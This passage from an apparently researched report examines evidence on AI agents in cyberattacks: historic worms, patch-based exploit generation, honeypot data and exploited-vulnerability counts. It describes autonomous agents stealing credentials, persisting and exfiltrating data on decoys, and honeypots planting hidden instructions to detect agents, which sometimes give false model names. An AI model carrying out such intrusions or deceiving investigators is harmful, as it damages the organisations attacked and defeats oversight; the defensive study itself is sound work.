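NotPetya followed on June 27, 105 days after the fix. Attackers, whom the United States and Britain identified as Russian military intelligence, hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, a tax program that many companies in Ukraine used. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no practical way to recover their files. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion, a figure that the former homeland security adviser Tom Bossert confirmed to *Wired*. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million and had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers.

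Most worms repeat the same break-in on each machine, so a patched machine is safe. NotPetya also took passwords from the memory of infected computers and used them to log in to others through Windows' own administration tools. One unpatched machine where an administrator had recently logged in could be enough to expose thousands of patched ones. *Wired* reported that the network of a large Ukrainian bank went down in 45 seconds. NotPetya automated some of the post-entry work that ransomware gangs usually did by hand, and did it much faster than any person could. This worked because many companies had set up their Windows networks in similar ways, and because the attackers wanted only to destroy. They had little control over the result, and NotPetya spread far beyond Ukraine, even to companies in Russia.

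### The MOVEit thefts

In 2023 the criminal group Cl0p began mass exploitation of a previously unknown flaw in MOVEit Transfer before any fix existed. Organisations use the program to exchange large files, often containing payroll or medical records. The attacks began on May 27, during a holiday weekend in the United States. By the time the program's maker released a fix on May 31, Cl0p had used an automated tool to copy data from servers around the world.

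The security company Emsisoft eventually counted more than 2,700 affected organisations and about 95 million people. Many of those organisations did not run MOVEit themselves. A break-in at the payroll company Zellis, for example, exposed data on staff at the BBC and British Airways.

Cl0p avoided most of the labour that limits ransomware gangs. The valuable files were on the first machine it entered, so it did not have to explore the victim's network, and it told victims to get in touch instead of contacting each one. The negotiation firm Coveware estimated that the campaign might earn $75 million to $100 million, mostly from a few large payments. But preparing it probably took considerable skill and patience. The investigation firm Kroll found signs that the group had been experimenting with the flaw since 2021. Criminals did not need AI to carry out such a campaign, but AI that finds similar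 flaws with less effort could make these campaigns more frequent.

### Writing exploits automatically before language models

In all of these attacks, people had written the exploit or chosen the passwords in advance. Researchers were trying to automate exploit writing well before language models could help. *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, 2008) starts from the fact that a fix often adds a check that rejects dangerous input. An input that fails the new check is therefore likely to trigger the flaw in the old version.

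Suppose a program adds 2 to a number supplied by the user and reserves that much memory. Computers store such numbers in limited space, so a number close to the maximum wraps round to zero when the program adds 2, and the program reserves far too little memory. The fix adds a check that the result is larger than the original number. The researchers' system worked in four steps:

1. It compared the two versions of the program and found the new check.
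2. It expressed the conditions for reaching and failing that check as a logical formula.
3. It used a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, to find a suitable input.
4. It tested that input on the old version.

Brumley and colleagues' system produced exploits for five Microsoft programs, usually within minutes and in one case in under 30 seconds. At the time, it took about 24 hours for 80% of computers to check Microsoft's update service for a new fix. The researchers argued that whoever received the fix first could attack most other users before those users could install it.

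Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) objected that the method of generating exploits from patches automated only the quickest of five steps. A person could usually work out which values triggered a flaw in a few minutes. It was much harder to deliver those values to the right part of the program, turn a crash into control of the machine, and make the exploit work on different versions. Skilled people already did all this by hand, and someone would probably have a working exploit within 24 hours of a major fix.

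The objection is mostly right, but it understates the results. One of the five exploits could read protected files on a web server, and another could freeze an entire computer. The other three initially crashed their programs, and taking control required repeated attempts. The method also covered only flaws that programmers had fixed by adding a check, and none of its three ways of building the formula worked on all five programs.

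Errata Security's 24 hours is a useful benchmark for AI. The PaperCut agents took under four hours, which is faster, but by less than a factor of ten. AI may make more difference to the many smaller fixes that no skilled person would have bothered to study.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried to automate the whole process in its Cyber Grand Challenge. In the final in August 2016, seven systems had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, exploit them on opponents' machines and repair their own copies, with no human help. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge* records 96 rounds over about nine hours. *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018) describes the system that came third. It combined fuzzing, which feeds a program many altered inputs and watches for crashes, with symbolic execution, which works out what input would make the program take a particular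 path. It crashed 42 of roughly 130 programs in the qualifying round.

The systems received programs without source code. *Rise of the HaCRS* (2017) notes that these ranged from text-based games to web servers. The organisers had recreated some famous flaws, and Dark Reading's *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* reported that six of the seven systems repaired the one that the Slammer worm exploited. Such a repair might not have stopped the real worm, because its victims had not installed a fix that Microsoft had released six months earlier.

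But DARPA had made the task much easier than real hacking. The programs ran on a purpose-built operating system with seven system calls (the requests a program can make to the operating system), compared with more than 300 in Linux. Each team had 64 powerful servers, and the competing systems did not have to explore a company's network after breaking in. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues compared the contest to DARPA's first race for self-driving cars, held in an empty desert, and expected the competing systems to struggle with real software.

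The winner, Mayhem, then entered a contest against some of the world's best human hackers. The programme's manager, Mike Walker, said that any result but last place "would be shocking" (DARPA, 2016). Mayhem finished last, although it was briefly ahead of some human teams. DARPA's next contest of this kind, which ended in 2025, used real open-source software and gave the teams language models (Zhang, Park and colleagues, *SoK*, 2026).

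### Where automation was strong and where it was weak

The table compares the six attacks. Its last column leaves out preparation, which the attackers did once for all victims.

| Attack | Speed | Reach | Depth of access | Human labour per victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer, 2003 | Over 90% of vulnerable machines in 10 minutes | At least 75,000 machines | One server at a time, used only to spread | None |
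| Witty, 2004 | Most victims in 45 minutes | At most about 12,000 machines | One machine at a time, with disk damage | None |
| Mirai, 2016 | About 64,500 devices in 20 hours | 600,000 devices at its peak | Control of a device until it restarted | None to infect a device; operators chose whom to flood |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Over 200,000 victims in two days | 150 countries | Files on each infected computer | None to infect a computer; some to handle payments |
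| NotPetya, 2017 | One bank's network in 45 seconds | Companies in Ukraine and worldwide | Whole Windows networks, destroyed | None |
| MOVEit, 2023 | Thefts began four days before the fix | More than 2,700 organisations, many through suppliers | Files on one type of server | Little for theft; more for negotiation |

Conventional automation could already spread a working exploit nearly as fast as possible. Slammer infected nearly all its targets before anyone could respond, and bandwidth limited its spread more than lack of intelligence did. An AI agent that analyzed each machine would have been slower. Automation could also cause enormous damage when the attacker did not care who was harmed. NotPetya did more than $10 billion of damage without AI, and any estimate of the harm from a simultaneous attack with AI has to start from that baseline.

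Automation was weaker at preparing an attack, because people still had to find the flaw and usually write the exploit. It was weakest after entry, because networks differ and the attacker may want something more specific than destruction. NotPetya could take over a network if it found the right passwords in memory, but otherwise it could not search for another route. It also could not recognise a company's most valuable records or judge what the company would pay to keep them private. Cl0p avoided this problem by targeting a program that stored the valuable files.

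## What honeypots and network sensors record

Researchers timed the worms of the early 2000s precisely by recording traffic to unused internet addresses. Sensors of this kind still give the most direct view of everyday automated attacks, but it is much harder to tell from their records which attacks involve AI.

### What sensors can and cannot see

Nobody has an ordinary reason to contact an unused address, so almost everything that arrives there comes from a scanner, a worm or a misconfigured machine. Researchers call a monitored range of unused addresses a network telescope. Suppose it covers a share *f* of all addresses and a scanner tries *n* addresses at random. The chance that at least one try lands in the telescope is

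1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

A network telescope that monitors 1/256 of all IPv4 addresses has a 98% chance of detecting a scanner that probes 1,000 addresses at random. If an attacker instead takes 1,000 addresses from a list of known web servers, the telescope records nothing, because it monitors only unused addresses and none of them are on the list.

A network telescope also does not reply to the traffic it receives. It could still capture Slammer, which fitted into a single message, but most attacks start with a request to connect and go no further without an answer. Simple honeypots answer by imitating a login prompt and a few commands, while others run real software. Saidi, Gasser and colleagues analysed about 400 million sessions from one worldwide honeypot network over 15 months.

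Honeypots sometimes record skilled attackers too. Amazon says that Sandworm, a hacking group tied to Russia, tried to exploit one of the company's decoys, which looked like a security appliance. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, says that in October 2026 the same network recorded an attempt to exploit a flaw called PHP2Shell four days before its public disclosure.

Attackers who choose their victims in advance are much less likely to touch a decoy. IBTimes UK's *Root Access in 11 Minutes* describes AI agents that attacked universities in East Asia from a supplied list of addresses. Amazon discovered the operation because the attacker had left a server open to the internet, which let investigators read the agents' instructions and activity. Decoys also record little of an intrusion that begins with a stolen password or a tampered software update, as NotPetya did. A decoy usually has no real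 company network behind it, so it gives limited evidence about what attackers do after they get in, where AI agents may help them most.

### Ordinary attacks in 2026

SSH is a standard way to log in to a server remotely and run commands on it, and attackers constantly guess SSH passwords. *Ghost Without Shell* (Valeros, Sladić and Garcia, 2026), from the Czech Technical University, examines what attackers do once they get in. The study's eleven SSH honeypots recorded 177,622 logged-in sessions in 15 days, about one per honeypot every 80 seconds. Of these, 99.23% were non-interactive, meaning a program logged in, ran a command and left without opening a shell to type in. Only 0.10%, fewer than 200 sessions, were interactive.

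Most of the common commands gathered basic facts about the machine, such as its operating system, processor count and graphics hardware. Help Net Security's *Non-interactive SSH attacks dominate after login* reports that the ten most common commands made up 41.59% of the non-interactive traffic. In another 2,178 sessions, attackers tested whether the machine was real, for example by asking it to do arithmetic or to save a file and read it back. A honeypot that fails such a test may not record the rest of the attack.

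The SANS Internet Storm Center warns that a session that only gathers information is often the first half of an attack. In such attacks, the operator assesses the machine first and returns later with a program suited to it.

This pattern is older than AI agents. In the Czech organisation CZ.NIC's archive of more than 400 million honeypot sessions, which goes back to 2017, non-interactive traffic has been the majority since about 2018. During the same weeks as the university study, 92.67% of the CZ.NIC sessions with any commands contained exactly one.

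Valeros and colleagues also searched their sessions for the names of AI models and for text meant to manipulate a language model, and found neither. This is weak evidence that agents were absent, because an agent can run commands, such as checking a server's processor count, without naming its model. A non-interactive session doesn't rule out AI either, because if a harness logs in again for every command, an agent's work will appear as a series of short visits, much like a scanner's.

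### Amazon's decoy network

Amazon's MadPot network has tens of thousands of decoys and records nearly two billion interactions a day. Moses gave an earlier average of about 750 million a day in Computer Weekly's *How AWS is protecting customers from cyber threats*. The increase could come from more attacks, more decoys or both, so it does not show how fast attacks are growing.

On December 3, 2026, Amazon presented a study of a year of MadPot data. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026) reports that the median time until first contact with a new sensor fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026. The fastest contact took 87 seconds.

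Other accounts define the median more narrowly. Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) defines it as the time until the first exploit against AI software, and Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) applies it only to decoys that imitate AI systems. These versions are more plausible, because a typical wait of 19.5 hours for any contact at all is hard to reconcile with other reports. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had already described the discovery of a new sensor within about 90 seconds, and Computer Weekly reported attacks within three minutes.

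The fall from 19.5 hours to 107 minutes therefore probably reflects how quickly attackers have taken an interest in a new kind of target, and it doesn't show that they used AI. Servers that run AI models are attractive because they may offer cloud passwords, sensitive data and computing power. Infobae reports that attempts to exploit known flaws in widely used AI software rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third, while attempts against other technologies rose by about 80%.

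Even after that ninefold rise, attacks on AI software were a tiny part of the total. Two billion interactions a day is about 184 billion in a quarter, so the 6.2 million exploit attempts amount to roughly one per 30,000 interactions. This ratio is approximate because one exploit attempt may involve several interactions.

### The intruder that took 94 actions

One MadPot decoy imitated a server using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools. It offered tools that appeared to hand out cloud credentials and run commands. A visitor asked for the list of tools. It correctly used one to take the fake credentials 348 milliseconds after receiving the tools' descriptions. The visitor tested the credentials within ten seconds and soon opened a second connection through SSH.

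The visitor took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error. It set up scheduled tasks to keep its access, listed storage areas and user accounts, and requested a key to Amazon's service for running AI models. It also tried five ways to copy out the fake data, changing its method after each failure.

Amazon concluded with "moderate confidence" that the visitor was an autonomous agent, partly by ruling out a person and a fixed script. A person would have needed hours to understand the unfamiliar tools and would probably have made a typing error. A fixed script could have matched the pace but could not have called tools it wasn't written to use. The timing also suggested an agent. About a quarter of the actions followed the previous one within half a second, while the longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when the visitor changed strategy.

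The first step is weaker evidence of an agent than the rest. A script could search tool descriptions for words such as "credentials", and 348 milliseconds is very fast for a language model to read a list and choose from it. The changes in method after each failure are harder to explain without an agent. Some of the fastest actions may have come from short scripts that the agent wrote, or from several commands that its harness ran together.

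MadPot also captured more direct evidence between October 3 and November 5, 2026, in requests from agents running on ARTEX, an open-source framework for testing security. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that the agents stole keys to AI services and used them to pay for more searching. Some of their requests went to decoys that imitated services for reaching language models, and these requests contained records of the attacks. A harness sends its record to the model at every step, so an agent that tries to run on a decoy can reveal the whole operation. Amazon cautioned that the agents had not necessarily broken into every target in those records.

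### How often agents appear

Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, designed a honeypot specifically to find agents. Reworr and Volkov (2025), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, describe a decoy SSH server with instructions to language models hidden in its login message, files and replies to commands. The test has two parts:

1. A hidden instruction asks the visitor to do something unrelated to the attack. An ordinary script ignores it, while an agent may obey.
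2. If the visitor obeys, the researchers check how quickly it responds. Their own test agents usually answered within 1.7 seconds, faster than a person could read the instruction and type a reply.

Identifying an AI agent requires checking both how fast a visitor responds and whether it follows a hidden instruction. Speed alone does not separate agents from ordinary bots, which responded in a median of 0.69 seconds. A person can also follow a hidden instruction. One visitor did so but often waited more than ten seconds between commands, and the researchers thought it was probably human.

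Palisade Research's public *LLM Agent Honeypot* dashboard, with data up to December 2025, lists 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents that passed the first part of the test and 3 confirmed agents that passed both. That is 0.84 potential agents and 0.18 confirmed agents per million interactions. With only three confirmed cases, the underlying rate of confirmed agents is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.04 to 0.5 per million.

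These rates are probably too low, even for 2025. The decoys covered only SSH, and the original deployment used just ten addresses. An agent may also write a script that attacks thousands of machines on its own, so no model reads the hidden instruction. The rates are also calculated per interaction, and the busiest address alone made 156,368 attempts, over 11,000 times the number of potential agents from all addresses. Agents could therefore be a much larger share of attackers than of interactions.

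Newer models also recognise hidden instructions more often. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) tested such instructions in 30 attacks by agents running five models. None of the agents gave its real name, and all identified the text as an attempt to manipulate them. They still sent 27 replies to the address in the instruction, so the method can still reveal an agent's presence. But many concluded that the server was a trap and told their operator.

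The 2026 evidence is too limited to update Palisade's rate. At 0.84 per million, the 177,622 sessions in the Czech study would contain an average of 0.15 detectable agents. Even if agents had become ten times as common, the expected number would be 1.5, with about a 22% chance of seeing none. Pasquini and colleagues recorded real attacks by agents in a small internet deployment, but they call these findings sparse and give no overall rate.

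### Identifying the model and harness

Pasquini and colleagues mainly wanted to identify the model and harness an attacker was using. Their decoys offer the visitor something valuable in exchange for useful evidence. One decoy offers the keys to software at electrical substations. To get them, the visitor must first name its model, supposedly as a technical requirement of the connection, and then write a log entry, a risk assessment and a rollback plan.

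Agents gave at least one false model name in 32% of runs, often that of an outdated model. The researchers therefore took the first properly formed name that was not on a list of common false ones. This identified the right model in 89% of runs, compared with 76% when taking the first name given.

If there is no usable name, the system examines the visitor's writing. It breaks the text into runs of two to five characters and gives more weight to distinctive ones. Averaging over everything the visitor wrote gives a list of numbers, or vector, *f*. Each known model *m* has a similar vector, *T*<sub>*m*</sub>, from earlier test attacks, and *μ* is the average of all those earlier attacks. The system chooses the model with the highest value of

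cos(*f* − *μ*, *T*<sub>*m*</sub> − *μ*)

This is the model whose writing differs from the average in the most similar way. Writing alone identified the right one of 15 models in 36% to 54% of runs, depending on the decoy and the test, compared with about 7% for a random guess. Combining writing with the declared names raised accuracy to between 90% and 92%.

Technical behavior can reveal which harness an attacker is using. Some harnesses mask part of anything that looks like a password before the model sees it, so one decoy leaks three credentials in different formats and records which one comes back and whether part of it is missing. The decoy also delays one response by 150 seconds to measure how long the harness waits, and checks whether the harness sends several requests at once. These signs correctly identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92% of runs.

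An attacker can defeat part of this method by telling the agent to give a false name. When researchers tested this with six models, the agents gave the assigned false name in 92% of runs, and the accuracy of declared names fell from 95% to 8%. The accuracy of the writing test fell only from 81% to 77%, but the system already had writing samples from all six models on the same decoy. An investigator may not have such samples for a new model.

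All of these tests used agents as visitors, so they do not show how often the system would mistake a script or a person for an agent. That error rate matters when agents are rare. If one session in a million came from an agent, and a detector wrongly flagged one in 100,000 of the others, it would raise about ten false alarms for every real agent. The decoys should prevent many of these errors because an ordinary scanner can't write a risk assessment, though a person who wrote one could still be mistaken for an agent.

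### What counts as an AI bot

Companies that protect websites count bots, which are automated visitors of any kind. The French technology company Thales has reported a 12.5-fold rise in "AI-driven bot attacks". This figure would measure the growth of AI hacking only if every visit counted was controlled by AI and was an attempt to break in. Data from other companies shows that both conditions are hard to meet.

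Bots often falsely identify themselves as AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bots Hide Behind AI Agent Names to Hunt for Secrets* reports figures from the security company Cequence on bots that used AI agents' names while searching for passwords and keys. Their visits rose from fewer than 30 a day in May 2026 to about 1,450 in mid-October. A count based on the names bots use would show AI attacks growing at least 48-fold in five months, even if all these bots were ordinary scripts.

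Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (2026) reports that an online marketplace received 414,210 visits in one week under the name of a popular AI agent. The visits came from an operation trying stolen usernames and passwords in bulk, which doesn't require AI. At a telecom company, by contrast, a real AI agent presented itself as an ordinary desktop browser. The company's human customers took about two weeks to adopt a new browser version, but about 98% of the agent's traffic switched within 48 hours, which suggested that one operator controlled it all.

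Much genuine AI traffic is harmless. In another Cequence sample, 85% of 281,627 agent visits involved only reading pages or comparing products. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) cites a finding by the security company Human Security that AI-driven traffic nearly tripled in 2025, with 77% of agent traffic going to product search pages. Even logging in or filling a shopping cart can be legitimate. Help Net Security's *Somewhere in your traffic logs, a bot is doing more than looking* (2026) reports that the internet company Akamai saw verified AI crawlers increasingly send the type of request that websites use for these actions.

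The word "attack" is another problem, because companies that sell bot protection commonly use it for copying prices or buying up tickets as well as stealing accounts. Thales's figure may accurately describe what its systems classify as AI-driven attacks, but without a breakdown by purpose and a reliable way to identify AI, it is poor evidence of how many computers AI is helping criminals break into.

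### Why traffic is a poor guide to harm

Let *a* be the share of attack attempts that come from agents, and let *k* be the average harm from an agent's attempt divided by the average harm from any other attempt. The agents' share of total harm is then

*ak* / (*ak* + 1 − *a*)

The share of harm that agents cause depends on *k*, the average harm from an agent's attempt divided by the average harm from an ordinary one. At Palisade's rate of 0.84 potential agents per million interactions, agents would cause less than 0.1% of the harm if *k* were 1,000, and half of it if *k* were about 1.2 million. Such a large ratio is possible because most ordinary attempts fail or only collect a few facts about a machine, while a single agent that takes over a company's network could cost the company millions of dollars. Researchers cannot estimate *k* from sensor data, because sensors measure attempts and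 a decoy has no business to interrupt or real customer records to lose.

Traffic volume is a good guide to harm only when the traffic itself does the damage, as it did when Slammer clogged networks and Mirai flooded websites. The PaperCut agents broke into at least 440 installations. An average honeypot in the Czech study recorded 440 logins in about ten hours, and those logins caused no losses.

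## Counts of disclosed and exploited vulnerabilities

Security companies and governments also keep lists of flaws, including those attackers have used. These lists help test two of the threat models: faster use of patched flaws and zero-day discovery at scale. They are no better than sensors at measuring harm, because each flaw counts once whether attackers use it on one server or a million.

### How a flaw gets onto a list

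A flaw enters the CVE catalogue when a CVE Numbering Authority gives it a number and publishes a short description. These authorities include software makers, which number flaws in their own products, and security companies, which also number flaws in products made by others. An authority doesn't need evidence of an attack to list a flaw. SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026) explains that any weakness affecting confidentiality, integrity or availability qualifies, so many ordinary bug fixes in the Linux kernel can produce an entry. In July 2026 the kernel team published 432 entries in two days.

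Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that cloud companies often fix flaws that AI finds in their own services without requesting a CVE number, so those flaws never get a CVE entry. CVE entries also have no standard label for AI discovery, so nobody knows how many of the listed flaws were found by AI.

Organisations use different evidence to decide whether attackers have exploited a flaw. Google Threat Intelligence Group combines its own investigations with public reports that it considers reliable. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about flaws, accepts evidence from many more places. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counts 79 sources that were the first to report an exploited flaw in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck also runs decoys with real vulnerable software, which it calls canaries. CISA, the US government's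 cybersecurity agency, keeps a shorter list. When it started the list in 2021, it required each flaw to have a CVE number, reliable evidence of attacks and a clear step that defenders could take. A listing gives federal agencies a deadline for dealing with the flaw.

For the first half of 2026, VulnCheck listed 495 newly exploited flaws, while Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) gives 239 for Flashpoint's own list and 82 for CISA's. VulnCheck's canaries recorded attacks on 61 of its 495 flaws, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. VulnCheck adds a flaw when evidence of exploitation first appears, so its count can include flaws that have been public for years.

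### Google's count

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports its main figures. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, but the monthly number of exploited flaws was much higher than in 2025.

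| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 | 7.5 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| N-days, by subtraction | 2.5 | 7 | 4.5 |

N-days account for 4.5 of the 7.5 additional flaws per month, or 60%. This share is uncertain because Google rounded the averages. Its raw totals were 127 flaws in 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026, an increase of 7.0 per month. An average of "8" could be anything from 7.5 to 8.5, and "11" could be 10.5 to 11.5, so the n-day share could be anywhere from about 43% to 72%. Google's earlier count of 90 zero-days in 2025 works out at 7.5 per month, which would put the share in the lower part of that range. It is clearer that n-days grew faster in percentage terms, since they at least roughly doubled while zero-days rose by between a quarter and a half.

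Zero-days still rose meaningfully. At 11 per month, 2026 would end with about 130, compared with 60 to 100 a year recently. However, 22 of this year's zero-days so far came in August, and the other seven months averaged about nine. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) quotes Google's warning that bursts of attacker activity and the timing of software makers' announcements can easily move such small monthly counts. One campaign can also add more than one zero-day, and the PaperCut attackers used two in the same program. A few more months near 22 would be much stronger evidence of zero-day discovery at scale than one such month.

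### VulnCheck's count

VulnCheck found much slower growth. It counted 495 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of new CVEs rose by 45%. Its figures imply about 434 exploited flaws in the first half of 2025, and so growth of about 14% in a year, although Bressers's podcast summary, *VulnCheck's State of Exploitation Report with Patrick Garrity* (2026), reports no year-over-year growth. The 14% is close to the 15% rise for 2025 reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026). On this broader list, exploitation grew about as fast as before, as the continuity model predicts. However, VulnCheck's data stop in June and miss the August jump in Google's data.

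VulnCheck's figures show that the median time from a CVE's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, which suggests that attackers became faster. The share of flaws that attackers had exploited by publication day also fell, from 28.93% to 23.43%, which seems to suggest the opposite. The full breakdown in *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) shows how both can be true.

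| Time from CVE publication to evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By publication day | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| 1 to 2 years | 92 (10%) | 56 (11%) |
| More than 2 years | 228 (26%) | 92 (19%) |

The share of listed flaws exploited within 31 days hardly changed, at 38% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The median fell by 40 days because flaws more than two years old made up less of the list and flaws between one month and one year old made up more. The fall therefore matters little to an organisation that installs every update within a month.

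However, the pattern did change within that first month. In the first half of 2026, attackers began exploiting 75 flaws between one and 31 days after publication, almost as many as in all of 2025. This is consistent with attackers exploiting patched flaws sooner, and with Google's finding that n-days grew fastest. This evidence is imperfect because a CVE's publication date can differ from the date of the fix. Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine that some flaws appear in public advisories, and attackers exploit them, before the CVE is published. A flaw in the table's first row is therefore not always a zero-day.

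Garrity also examined 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI's help. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, which Garrity compares with an overall rate of 1.4%. But the overall rate is calculated by dividing all 495 newly exploited flaws, regardless of age, by the roughly 35,000 CVEs published in the same six months. Only 347 of the 495 were exploited within a year of publication, so attackers used at most about 1% of the newly published flaws. The flaws found with AI's help may therefore be slightly more attractive to attackers than average, although with only 14 cases, the 95% confidence interval for their exploitation rate is about 0.7% to 2.2%.

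Half of the flaws Google identified as likely AI discoveries let an attacker run code remotely on the victim's machine, compared with 26% of the others. Google attributes much of the difference to researchers pointing their AI agents at important infrastructure instead of searching all software equally.

### How an average delay can be negative

Mandiant, Google's incident response company, has found that the average time to exploit a flaw is now negative, meaning that on average the attack comes before the fix. VulnCheck reports a median of 80 days, but it calculates a different quantity.

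The mean delay from fix to first attack can be negative even when most attacks come after the fix, and it depends heavily on whether the list includes old flaws. For example, if attackers first exploited two flaws 200 and 60 days before their fixes, and five others 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40 days after theirs, the two early attacks pull the mean down to −22 days, while the median is 10 days. Adding a flaw that nobody exploited until four years after its fix raises the mean to 163 days but the median only to 15. VulnCheck's list includes many old flaws. Its median could turn negative only if attackers exploited more than half of the listed flaws before publication, and in 2026 they had exploited fewer than a quarter by publication day.

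Other companies report different averages. TechRadar's *Forget zero-days* (2026) reports that Flashpoint's average fell from 745 days to 44 over several years. Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026) gives an average of three days for the third quarter of 2026, from the security company Rapid7, based on only 43 newly exploited flaws, all of high or critical severity.

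The average delay between disclosure and attack can also fall when attackers are no faster. A flaw disclosed last month cannot yet have been attacked two years after its disclosure, so statistics that group flaws by year of disclosure always show short delays for the latest year. Those delays lengthen as later attacks are recorded. A surge in disclosures also lowers the median delay in lists like VulnCheck's. If 45% more flaws are disclosed, more of the flaws that attackers pick will be new.

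### From defensive discovery to attack

AI can speed up exploitation even when the attackers don't use it. An AI agent from the security company Hacktron discovered CVE-2026-1731, a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote support software that let anyone run commands without logging in. One group of attackers exploited the flaw within four days of its public disclosure, and five more did so within seven. They stole data and installed cryptocurrency miners and other malware.

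Google calls such cases an early indicator, not an established trend. These attackers may have needed no AI, since they knew from the disclosure that a valuable flaw existed and roughly where it was. Whether the discovery did more good than harm depends on how likely someone else was to find the same flaw, a question Rescorla raised.

The PHP flaws of October 2026 were evidently likely to be found by more than one party. PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites, and the two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, let an attacker take over a server without logging in. According to AI Central (2026), the security company Calif found them in August with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wiz, a security company owned by Google, found them independently a few days later with Gemini 4 Argon. In Ozment's data from the early 2000s, only 7.7% of flaws had more than one finder. Tom's Hardware's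 *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that a few of PHP's maintainers had known of the underlying problem for two years without recognising how dangerous it was.

The finders kept the flaws private while PHP's developers prepared a fix, but the secret did not quite last. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (2026) and later reports give this sequence:

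- On October 17, someone tried to exploit the flaws on one of Amazon's decoys. Amazon does not know how the attacker learned of them.
- On October 20, a user of the forum Hacker News leaked some details.
- On October 21, about 12 hours before the fixes came out, Amazon's decoys began to record test versions of an exploit, apparently from several attackers. It was unclear whether they would have worked on real servers. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, reported thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and then millions.
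- On October 24, attackers ran commands on three decoys belonging to the researcher Adel Karimi. Origo's *Milliónyi weboldalt érinthet a veszély* (2026) counts 35 successes, on machines deliberately set up to make the attack easy.
- On October 26, CISA added the flaws to its list.

The time to exploit was therefore minus four days measured to the first attempt, three days to the first confirmed success and five days to CISA's listing. The October 17 attacker could have heard about the undisclosed flaws from someone who knew of them, or found them independently. Independent discovery is plausible because two research teams had just found the flaws within days of each other. If the attacker did find them independently, keeping the flaws private longer would have helped that attacker.

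Confirmed harm was much harder to find than exploitation attempts. In Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly noted a lack of known break-ins but warned that they often come to light weeks or months later. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew a claim that attackers had used the PHP flaws against a European government.

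Many servers will stay vulnerable, however. About a week after the fix, the internet-scanning company Censys counted 32.5 million PHP services with vulnerable version numbers and 11.2 million with fixed ones. The first figure is probably too high, because some Linux distributions repair PHP without changing its version number. But Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* (2026) notes that PHP's developers will not fix versions 5.4 to 7.3.

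### Whether attackers' use of AI explains the rise

Google says it is "possible" that attackers are using AI to compare patched and unpatched software, read announcements and adapt published exploits. Several other explanations fit the same numbers.

The simplest explanation for the rise in exploited flaws is that attackers have more flaws to choose from. TechTarget's *News brief* (2026) reports more than 48,000 CVEs in 2025, or about 4,000 per month. Google's figures imply about 7,600 per month for January to August 2026. Disclosures therefore rose by about 90% and exploited flaws by 67%, so the ratio of exploited to disclosed flaws fell slightly, from about 0.26% to 0.23%. The growth in disclosures could account for the whole increase in exploited flaws, even if attackers had not changed their methods.

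Many of the additional CVEs are of little use to attackers. ilSoftware.it's *L'AI sta raddoppiando le falle software scoperte* (2026) reports that Google's data included about 5,000 CVEs for the Linux kernel, none of them exploited zero-days. The number of exploited flaws that Google rates high-risk rose from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in eight months, a fourfold increase in the monthly rate. Disclosures of high-risk flaws grew quickly too, but by less, from 131 in January to 350 in August. The growth in disclosures may therefore not explain all the growth in exploited high-risk flaws, unless Google raises a flaw's rating once attackers start using it.

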